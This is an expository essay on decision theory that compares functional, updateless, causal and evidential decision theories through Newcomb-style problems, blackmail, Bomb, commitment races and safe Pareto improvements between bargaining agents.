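Dai's rule depends on what would follow if a program returned one output instead of another, but nobody has written the subroutine that is meant to work this out. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the same idea a form that philosophers could compare directly with CDT. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The theory builds on UDT and on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010. It adds a formula modelled on CDT's and an account of which correlations an agent should consider.

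### Two calculators and one sum

Suppose two people on opposite sides of the world each enter 6,288 + 1,048 into a calculator. Neither calculator affects the other, but both display 7,336 because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on that function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a mere correlation, because one would still be pink if the other person had bought a green one.

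On this account, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. The model computes the answer that the agent will later reach, so the forecast and the choice depend on the same function. A flawed model weakens the connection without removing it.

FDT therefore treats a predictor differently from the bodily condition that makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. The condition doesn't compute the agent's decision, so FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. FDT also recommends taking one box, as EDT does. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent couldn't consistently do both.

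Yudkowsky defended this combination in 2010 by imagining someone offers a follower of CDT two binding commitments. The first, which starts before the forecast, is to take only the opaque box. The second, which starts before any cancer spreads, is never to smoke. She would accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A causal theorist can agree and still take both boxes when she has made no such commitment.

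### Calculating the best output

Where CDT's formula intervenes on the act, FDT's intervenes on the decision function F that produces the act. It scores each possible output a by

E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

The input x includes everything the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's graph has one arrow from F(x) to its act and another from F(x) to the forecast. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the calculation runs as follows:

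1. Set F(x) to "one box". The probability that the million is there becomes 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
2. Set F(x) to "two boxes". The probability falls to 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
3. Return the output with the higher value, which is "one box".

An agent that follows this argument can soon be almost certain that it will take one box, and therefore that the box is full. It still doesn't switch to taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, because when it considers doing so, it supposes that F(x) is "two boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty.

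An observation changes the function's input, and so changes which output the agent imagines being different. The agent still considers the possibilities that the observation rules out. FDT therefore agrees with UDT that the agent should leave the $1,000 after seeing the million, and that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, as UDT does, but left it out of the paper to keep the presentation simple.

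They also claim an advantage for FDT in Death in Damascus. If Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1 million, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, an FDT agent recognises that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000. If the man could also pay $1 for the coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival. But under CDT he treats Death's whereabouts as independent of his choice, so he acts as though one of the cities already offered at least a 50% chance, and he declines the coin. The same reasoning leads Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer to pay for a box that is probably empty.

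### Supposing that a function had a different output

If F returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. The second step of the calculation therefore requires working out what the world would be like if a mathematical falsehood were true.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general way to answer such questions. Their formula takes the graph of logical connections as given. The graph is easy to supply in Newcomb's problem, where we are told what the predictor does, but nobody has shown how an agent could infer one from observation. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Asking what would happen if the agent used some other function doesn't help, because the predictor studied the function the agent does use. The agent would still have to suppose that this function had given a different answer.

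Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. The false supposition that FDT recommends two boxes therefore implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Similarly, an agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out no longer has coherent probabilities.

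Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. The comparison is fair for an agent that is still working out what its function returns. It is less helpful once the agent knows the answer, and the theory is supposed to guide the agent then too.

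### Predictors that have no model of the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their decision procedure. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. FDT would then seem to treat the forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Neal recommends the same in the town of Norwegian and Italian settlers. MacAskill thinks this implication of FDT removes much of the reason for adopting it, because the intuition in favour of one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

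*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, which implies that the agent should take one box. But the usual statement of the problem mentions only the predictor's accuracy, so the defence covers fewer cases than that statement allows.

The researcher Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, was willing to accept that FDT might recommend two boxes against such weak predictors. He also suggested that a Scot's choice and the forecast could be partly connected. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it influences how they choose. If a Scot who read it imagines choosing differently, he might have to imagine the other readers doing so too, though they may be too few to change the forecast.

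MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which the physical process that determines whether the box is filled gradually comes to resemble a predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski replied that any theory that maximises expected value switches abruptly when one option overtakes another. That is a good answer if dependence on a function comes in degrees, but FDT then needs a way to measure those degrees.

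There may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign only when ours doesn't. The two calculators do the same sums if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means what it means here. MacAskill holds that nothing in the machines themselves settles which is the case. Demski answered that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs there to be facts about what a machine computes. Neal's argument that the agent might be a simulation depends on such facts too, so the difficulty isn't unique to FDT.

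*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues both that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its recommendations are implausible. These complaints are compatible because some examples specify the connection that FDT leaves undefined, and in those examples FDT does recommend something.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known example is one of these. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise, she put nothing there. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has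 no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box. The reason appears when one compares the two policies before the forecast:

| On seeing the bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Finds no bomb and pays nothing | Burns to death |
| Take Right | Finds the bomb and pays $100 | Finds no bomb and pays nothing |

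Let D be the number of dollars the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. A policy of taking Left costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average, and one of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 billion, the risk costs the agent a trillionth of a cent, and people accept far greater risks to save $100.

MacAskill thinks the example refutes FDT because FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. Demski replied that an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who calls a bet irrational because he lost it, though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Demski thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that one should judge a theory by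 how its followers do across all the ways the situation could have turned out.

Guaranteed Payoffs isn't a neutral test of decision theories. The hitchhiker who pays the driver after reaching home also violates it, so anyone who thinks he should pay has already rejected it. But comparing the agent to the gambler doesn't work, because the gambler has nothing left to decide, while the agent can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

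The case for paying the driver also doesn't carry over to Bomb. The hitchhiker is alive because the driver foresaw that he would pay. The agent in Bomb has gained nothing from being expected to take Left, because the predictor expected it to take Right. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the hitchhiker should therefore pay and this agent should take Right. In this respect Bomb resembles counterfactual mugging, with death in place of a $100 loss. Someone who pays Omega only because paying was the best policy beforehand has no principled reason to refuse to take Left in Bomb.

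One reader noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take Left. The real agent can then take Right on seeing a bomb without affecting the forecast, and UDT also recommends this. If the simulation sees a bomb, then an agent inclined to take Left that sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. Even CDT would then recommend Left, if the agent cares about saving its real counterpart $100. But an agent that cares only about whoever is now choosing would take Right. The reader conceded that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and can't mark one person in them as "me". MacAskill's objection still applies to an agent that is certain it is real.

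### A father who followed the same theory

Schwarz's example Procreation involves no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and knows that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The son would rather live miserably than never have existed. If FDT recommended having no child, his father would probably have had none, so under FDT the son should have the child. But he already exists, whatever he decides. A follower of CDT in the same position, whose father also followed FDT, has no child and lives happily.

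One reader objected that if every generation had certainly followed FDT, the story would have no consistent beginning. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the father probably followed FDT.

Defenders of FDT can't easily dismiss the case as one that penalises their theory, because by their own account the outcome depends on what FDT recommends in this problem. The case also separates being predicted from sharing a way of reasoning, which Newcomb's problem combines. The driver in the desert helps the hitchhiker because she predicts his choice, whereas the father predicts nothing about his son and merely reasons as his son does. An agent might sensibly honour its commitments to people who rely on predicting it without taking responsibility for everyone who reasons as it does.

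### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere, since one can always imagine someone who punishes its followers. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box.

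Schwarz's case of Newcomb's Revenge, whose demon rewards people who would take two boxes in the ordinary problem, tests this criterion. If both predictors are always right, and everyone takes both boxes when facing the demon, the payoffs are:

| Choice in the ordinary problem | Payoff in the ordinary problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

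A follower of FDT can take one box in the ordinary problem and two in Newcomb's Revenge, and the table assumes that she does. She still gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon looked at how she would choose in the ordinary problem.

The demon rewards behaviour regardless of which theory produces it, so she is no more prejudiced against a theory than Newcomb's predictor is. Her problem counts as unfair only because the rewarded behaviour belongs to a different dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares had already made this point about a mind reader who pays people she expects to take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. So Newcomb's Revenge is not a counterexample to their claim as they stated it. Schwarz objects that the restriction has no independent justification. He thinks the two cases are completely analogous, since each predictor rewards a disposition. A causal theorist can add that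 even in the ordinary problem the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't influence.

It is also unclear where one dilemma ends and another begins. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may find the box empty because of what it would have done on seeing the million. That version is fair only if seeing the box empty and seeing it full count as parts of a single dilemma. But then Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge could count as one dilemma too. Suppose a fair coin determines which of them the agent faces. An agent that takes one box in the ordinary problem averages $500,500, and an agent that takes two averages $501,000. The combined problem is fair by the stated criterion, and a theory that compares whole policies recommends taking two boxes in the ordinary problem, even after the agent has learned that it is facing the ordinary problem.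 FDT doesn't lose in the combined problem, but only because it no longer recommends taking one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention another difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent is always punished, while agents that follow other theories may escape. The game seems rigged against the FDT agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to exclude such games in a principled way.

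Demski proposed considering only problems that fit a tree of chance events and choices by a single player, with a payoff at the end of each branch. Such a tree cannot include a reward that depends on the player's theory. The policy with the highest expected value at the start of the tree then does best by definition. This makes the claim precise, but a causal theorist who judges acts from a later point in the tree has no reason to accept expected value at the start as a test of rationality.

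### How rare vengeful predictors would need to be

If one instead asks which disposition is more useful, the frequency of each kind of predictor matters. Let r be the share of Newcomb's Revenge among an agent's encounters with the two predictors. With the payoffs in the table, taking one box in the ordinary problem is the better disposition when

(1 − r) × 999,000 > r × 1,000,000

This holds when r is below about 0.4997. The reader told Schwarz that people often reward trustworthiness and that vengeful demons are rare. When the stakes are equal, that argument needs only most predictors to reward trustworthiness. If the vengeful predictors offered ten times as much, their share would have to be below about 9%.

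The reader's claim is plausible, but he gave no figures. Testing it would require comparing how people treat those they judge trustworthy and those they judge untrustworthy, weighted by the stakes. The comparison would have to include people who look for trusting partners to exploit, and employers who want someone willing to lie. In Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment, subjects expected cooperation more often from people who went on to cooperate, which supports the claim in one laboratory game.

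The evidence would also have to separate rewards for being predicted to keep one's word from rewards for having kept it in the past. If people trust someone because she has kept her word before, keeping it again helps cause their future trust, so CDT recommends it. Only dealings where nobody learns what the agent finally did can show an advantage for acting as if committed.

Even then, an agent might get the same rewards without FDT. Schwarz considers a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if she cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she counts two years when both stay silent and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse and may be better. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build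 a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this situation practically never arises.

### Theories of acts and theories of commitment

MacAskill suggests that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He compares CDT and EDT to the rule that you win at chess by checkmating the opponent's king, and FDT to advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT state what makes an act right. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that agents who *use* FDT do well, which is a claim about a way of making decisions.

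MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may then be to defect even though the right character is a cooperative one, because others can tell what sort of person one is. He sees no contradiction, since the act and the character are different things.

The proposal to treat UDT's advice as cooperation with one's past self extends this division and also applies to FDT. On this reading, CDT or EDT determines which act is rational, while FDT and UDT describe which commitments are worth having. An agent could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. It could then pay the driver without believing that paying affects the past or is rational when considered by itself.

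This removes part of the disagreement. A causal theorist can accept that the hitchhiker benefits from being someone who keeps his word, and can regard the work on policies and logical graphs as a study of which commitments are valuable. An agent that is truly bound by a commitment has nothing left to decide when it faces the bomb. But knowing which commitments are valuable doesn't help an agent that faces the bomb without having made one. CDT recommends that this agent pay the $100, while FDT's defenders still say that it should take Left.

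Demski also objects to keeping the two subjects apart. He thinks the best way of deciding should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. Followers of FDT would choose to keep using it, whereas followers of CDT and EDT would often choose to make their later decisions by FDT. MacAskill does not see this as a problem for CDT and EDT, because a useful character can produce some wrong acts.

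The commitments CDT recommends also differ from what FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of CDT would give up the theory for future problems but keep it for those already under way, as the agent with the lawyer did with Monday's boxes. Her general commitment would cover Bomb, where the predictor is long dead, only if she had made it before the predictor simulated her. To match FDT in every case, she would have to act on commitments that she never had a causal reason to make.

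## From 2010: threats, races to commit and the cost of ignoring what one learns

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Bomb want nothing from the agent. A blackmailer also forecasts what people will do, but he does it to get their money, and he may change his plans once he knows how they choose.

### Blackmail by a predictor

Suppose a blackmailer has letters whose publication would cost his victim $10,000, and he demands $1,000 to keep them private. Publishing them would bring him only trouble, which he values at −$500. He therefore threatens only people he expects to pay, but if one of them refuses, he publishes. If his forecasts are 99% accurate, the two policies cost the victim these amounts:

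| Victim's policy | Chance of a threat | Loss if threatened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $1,000 | $990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |

Refusing is the better policy when R × 1,000 exceeds (1 − R) × 10,000, that is, when R exceeds about 0.909. At an accuracy of 0.9, refusing is slightly worse than paying. A smaller demand is harder to deter. If the blackmailer asked for only $100, his accuracy would have to exceed 0.99 for refusing to be the better policy, because a mistaken threat would still cost the victim $10,000.

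A victim with a policy of refusing suffers for it only when the blackmailer predicts her wrongly. The same is true of the agent in Bomb, but not of the hitchhiker. Once the threat has arrived, CDT and EDT recommend paying, while UDT and FDT recommend refusing if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough. If she could have bound herself to refuse before the blackmailer made his prediction, CDT would have recommended doing so. By Gauthier's 1994 test, she should pay, because refusing would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted the policy. But a blackmailer who knew she applied this test would expect her to pay, and so would threaten her.

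EDT is also vulnerable to a letter that contains no threat. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, discusses a case called XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The agent knows this rule. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs $1 million, and the predictor asks for $1,000. An agent that has received the letter can infer that there was no disaster if it pays, and that there was one if it doesn't. An agent following EDT therefore pays the $1,000, because paying is evidence that it hasn't lost $1 million.

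Paying has no effect on the disaster, which happens 1% of the time under either policy. Agents that pay receive the letter whenever there is no disaster, and lose $10,990 on average. Agents that don't pay receive it only when there is a disaster, and lose $10,000 on average. CDT and UDT both recommend ignoring the letter.

### A threat made regardless of the forecast

The case for refusing blackmail depends on the blackmailer using his forecast to decide whom to threaten. Suppose instead that he has committed to threatening everyone and to publishing whenever anyone refuses, like Parfit's threat-fulfiller. Refusing then costs the victim $10,000 and paying costs $1,000, and no policy of hers would have prevented the threat. Even a victim who follows UDT will pay if she is sure he is this sort of blackmailer.

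This commitment is profitable for the blackmailer if more than a third of his victims pay, since he gains $1,000 from each who pays and loses $500 on each who refuses. He would do better by threatening only the payers, if he could identify them. But adjusting to what he learns about his victims would give them a reason to become refusers, which he avoids by committing himself without first learning about them.

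If a victim must choose her policy before she knows which kind of blackmailer she will meet, the better choice depends on how common each kind is. With the figures above and selective blackmailers who are 99% accurate, refusing is better only if fewer than about 9% of the blackmailers she might meet would threaten her regardless of her policy.

Defenders of updateless theories sometimes compare an indiscriminate blackmailer to a falling rock. Stepping out of a rock's way doesn't encourage more rocks to fall, so there is no point in standing firm. The comparison fits less well if someone pushed the rock because he expected people to step aside. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents that behave like rocks have no bargaining power in trades that depend on mutual prediction. According to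 the post, such agents are either as stupid as rocks or were made by a more intelligent being that had already settled its own commitments, in which case that being is the one to bargain with.

That is a good answer when the blackmailer predicted how this particular victim would respond, because her policy then influenced whether he made the threat. It fails when he committed himself before considering her. The victim can't tell from the threat which of these happened, and the blackmailer has strong reason to commit himself first.

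### An agent that can work out the forecast

An agent can also lose by learning too much about a predictor that isn't trying to harm it. In a 2010 version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can fully simulate the predictor, while the predictor has to rely on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions because it can't simulate the agent.

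An agent that follows UDT in its usual form reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns what the forecast is.
2. The forecast is now a settled mathematical fact, to which the agent assigns probability 1 whichever act it considers.
3. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

The predictor knows, without running a simulation, that the agent will work out the forecast and treat it as settled. He therefore predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows him doing so, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't run that simulation could have left with $1 million.

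Working out the forecast has the same effect as looking into the box. The agent ignores its observations, as UDT requires, but still acts on its calculations. It would do better to commit to taking one box before running the simulation. The predictor could foresee this commitment too, and the simulation would then show a full box.

Lack of trust can cause the same failure. In a formal version, the agent and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about the other. If the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's axioms lead only to truths, the agent can prove that the forecast will match its act, so it takes one box. If the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can calculate the forecast but can't prove that the forecast will be right, so it takes both boxes. One could defend the agent in the second case, since it has no grounds of its own for trusting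 the predictor.

Demski proposes a general way of choosing early. The agent reasons briefly, then uses its rough beliefs to select a policy for how to use everything it works out later. If it selects the policy early enough for the predictor to follow the selection, the predictor responds to the policy, so the best policy is to take one box predictably. Such an agent can also exploit a crude predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever he is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do so with a probability just above 95% and average about $1,000,050.

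The same method makes an agent pay in counterfactual mugging when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, if the agent selects its policy before it can calculate the digit. But the method gives no rule for when to select the policy. The agent has to wait until its beliefs are much better than noise, but select before it learns what it needs to ignore. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

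In one of Demski's examples, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. Planting them is a burden to the agent, but better than never existing. An agent using the method plants flowers only if it selects its policy before working out that it exists.

### A race between two drivers

When both parties can forecast and commit, each may want to settle its policy before learning about the other's. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what can then go wrong. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or drive straight on. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

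| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Drive straight | 5, 1 | −17, −17 |

If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, he gets 1 by swerving and −17 by driving straight, so he swerves and she gets 5. This is the leader's advantage from Bagwell's game, but here either driver can be the leader.

Now suppose each has to decide whether to throw out the wheel before learning what the other has done. A driver who waits will see whether the other has committed, and will swerve if so. If both wait, assume that they can agree to swerve. Let z be one driver's probability that the other commits early. Her expected payoffs are:

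Commit early: 5(1 − z) − 17z

Wait: 3(1 − z) + z

Committing is better when z is below 0.1. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the other driver will commit, committing is worth 3.9 and waiting 2.9, so she throws out her wheel. If he has the same beliefs about her, he throws out his, and they crash even though each made the best choice given their beliefs.

Those beliefs were badly wrong. If drivers who reason this way are common, the chance of meeting one who has committed is far above 5%. With accurate beliefs, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit 10% of the time. They then crash only once in a hundred games and average 2.8 each, slightly less than the 3 they would get if neither could commit early. But a driver needs time to form accurate beliefs, and the other driver may commit while she is thinking.

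Kokotajlo stresses that the race depends on what each agent had learned about the other when it made its choice, not really on clock time. Just by thinking about what the other will probably do, an agent may discover that the other is going to drive straight, and it will then want to swerve. If the other can foresee this, it has good reason to drive straight. Each is therefore under pressure to commit before thinking the matter through.

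He attributes the problem to agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect that to invite more threats later.

### When both sides want only what is fair

Commitments can collide even when neither agent is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each decide, before they meet, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

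The two definitions often give different answers. Suppose side A can gain up to 5 while side B gains 10, but each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two, so B gets nothing when A gets 10.

| | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If A follows the second definition and B the first, A insists on 6.67 and B insists on 10. These demands are incompatible, and each regards the other's as bullying. If both have committed to punishing bullies, they fight, even though both would have been better off with either division.

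Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough to see the danger and choose better commitments. He also considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. An artificial agent, he says, could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine that she could have bound herself to do it.

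Kokotajlo introduced these as strong claims, vaguely stated and weakly held, and his examples show that races could happen, not that they are likely. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, still treats the danger as unresolved. It suggests that AI systems might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such commitments could help the systems cooperate, since each could promise to cooperate only if the other had made the same promise. They could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

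### Why updatelessness does not end the race

A UDT agent has no need to hurry to commit, because it already acts as if committed, but this doesn't solve the problem. UDT recommends whatever policy looks best by the agent's prior. If the prior puts z at 5%, that policy is to drive straight, and an updateless driver keeps going even after seeing that the other has thrown out his wheel. A driver who follows CDT and hasn't committed would swerve and get 1 instead of −17.

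If the drivers know that they run the same program, UDT prevents the crash, because each compares the outcome where both commit, worth −17, with the outcome where both wait, worth 3. The danger arises when the agents' reasoning differs enough that neither agent's choice determines the other's.

An updateless driver could instead adopt the policy of swerving only if she sees that the other driver has committed. This policy never leads to a crash, but anyone who knows about it can commit and collect 5 from her. If she lets her action depend on what she learns about the other driver, she gives him some control over it, but if she ignores what she learns, she has to rely entirely on her prior. Demski faced the same trade-off in choosing when to select a policy.

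In the discussion under Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could add a stage, using very early beliefs to decide how later beliefs should select the policy. The researcher Martín Soto answered that further stages protect the agent from more harmful information but also leave more to the silly decisions of the earliest stage. He thinks the problem has no fully general solution, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has thought hard about that information, and so already learned what it wanted to ignore, or if it was lucky in its prior.

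An agent can't protect itself from others' influence by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on all it has learned, others can influence it just as before, and if not, the agent is acting on its prior.

The argument shows that "be updateless" is incomplete advice, because an agent also has to decide what to be updateless about. Agents can be partially updateless, taking account of some kinds of information and not others. Demski thinks mistakes in either direction are harmful. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that don't exist, and one that takes account of too much may miss chances to cooperate. Soto's argument leaves room for methods that work well in the situations agents actually meet, but it implies that their success will depend on what those situations are like, so no theorem about all possible priors can guarantee it.

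### Giving in some of the time

One reply to the whole problem is that commitment races tempt only agents who expect others to give in. If commitments brought no benefit, nobody would race to make them. An agent can remove the benefit without always refusing, as long as it gives in rarely enough.

Suppose two people have $10 to divide. One has bound himself to demand a certain amount, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. She thinks $5 each is fair. If he demands $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than the $5 he could have had by asking for a fair share. At the exact cutoff the figures are:

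| He demands | She accepts | He expects | She expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |

In Chicken, a driver who treats a payoff of 3 as fair can do the same to someone who has thrown out his wheel. If she drives straight with probability t, he expects 5(1 − t) − 17t, which is less than 3 when t exceeds 1/11. She therefore needs to drive straight only about 9% of the time. Even so, this lowers her own expected payoff from 1 to about −0.64. CDT and EDT both recommend swerving once she has seen that he has thrown out his wheel. UDT can recommend taking the risk if she assigns a high enough prior probability to the other driver foreseeing her policy and being deterred by it.

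This policy also works better than an all-or-nothing one when the two honestly disagree about what is fair. If he sincerely believes $5.50 is his fair share, she refuses only about 9% of the time, so a small disagreement causes a small loss on average.

But the policy deters only people who take it into account. Someone who committed himself to demanding $8 before he had thought about her will keep demanding it, and she will lose money by resisting him. He may have committed himself for much the same reason that she adopted her policy, fearing that a willingness to compromise would weaken his bargaining position. Whether she gains overall by resisting depends, as with blackmail, on how many of the people she meets made their demands after considering how others would respond.

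A more ambitious design rewards fair counterparts as well as frustrating greedy ones. The agent first tries to agree on a joint plan that both sides find fair. If that fails, it does whatever is best for itself while keeping the counterpart's expected payoff a little below what the fair plan would have given. The closer the counterpart comes to the agent's idea of fairness, the more the counterpart gets. Counterparts then gain by learning about the agent, so they have no reason to avoid doing so. This assumes that they can read the agent's policy and that their ideas of fairness are close enough to the agent's for the reward to be worth having.

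### Leaving room to reconsider

Another proposed remedy, open-minded updatelessness, deals with commitments that an agent made in ignorance. The agent still follows the policy that is best by its prior, but it revises the prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never conceived of. It then does what it would have committed to if it had considered that possibility from the start.

Suppose a driver settled on driving straight without considering that the other driver might do the same for the same reason. When this occurs to her, she asks what probability she would have given it at the outset. If the answer is 20%, committing was worth 0.6 and waiting 2.6, so she goes back to waiting. She changes her policy because she has thought of a new possibility. She would still ignore the sight of the other driver's wheel on the road, because that is ordinary evidence about a possibility she had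 already allowed for.

The remedy assumes that an agent can tell a new idea from new evidence, and can say what prior probability an idea would have had before anyone thought of it. It also assumes that the agent's commitment is a way of reasoning it can revise. A driver with no steering wheel, for example, can't turn even if he thinks of a good reason to. A counterpart who can choose which ideas to bring to the agent's attention may also pick the ones that make it give way.

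A compulsory delay would give agents time to think without relying on that distinction. Each party could announce a commitment that became binding only after a fixed period, then confirm or withdraw it at the end of that period in light of what the others had decided. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight could then withdraw. But someone has to enforce the delay, or all the parties have to adopt it before any of them commits. The delay can also start a new race over the final decisions.

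### Making a collision less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer's safe Pareto improvements leave the contest as it is and change what happens if it goes badly. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the parties would have bargained, so nobody has to estimate how likely a collision was.

Suppose the two drivers in Chicken are agents acting for two owners, who don't know how their agents will drive. The owners agree beforehand that if both agents go straight, the cars will brake automatically at the last moment, causing a bad jolt worth −5 to each owner instead of a crash worth −17. The other payoffs stay the same. If the agents drive as they would have anyway, neither owner can lose by the agreement, and both gain 12 whenever there would have been a crash. In the equilibrium where each agent commits early 10% of the time,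 each owner's average payoff rises from 2.8 to 2.92.

The condition about how the agents drive is essential, because agents that know about the brakes and care only about the new payoffs have less reason to wait. Committing early is now better whenever z is below 0.25, so in the new equilibrium each agent commits a quarter of the time. They collide in about 6% of games instead of 1%, and each owner averages 2.5, which is less than without the brakes.

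The owners therefore have to instruct their agents, before either agent commits itself, to treat the jolt as if it were the crash. Each owner also needs some assurance that the other's agent has the same instructions. If they can arrange this, CDT recommends it just as UDT does, because the instructions causally reduce the harm from a collision.

A safe Pareto improvement is appealing partly because it doesn't specify who should swerve or what division is fair. Two parties who can't agree on fairness may still agree that they would rather not crash. But the improvement leaves the struggle over the better outcome unchanged, including any advantage from committing first.

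## From 2004 to 2026: programs that read or simulate one another

Before two owners can agree on a safe Pareto improvement, each needs some assurance about the instructions the other has given their agent. If the agents are computer programs, an owner can get it by reading the other agent's code or by writing a program that reads it. The predictor is then an ordinary player with its own interests, and we can say exactly how it predicts.

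### Cooperating only with a copy

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard account of games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program.

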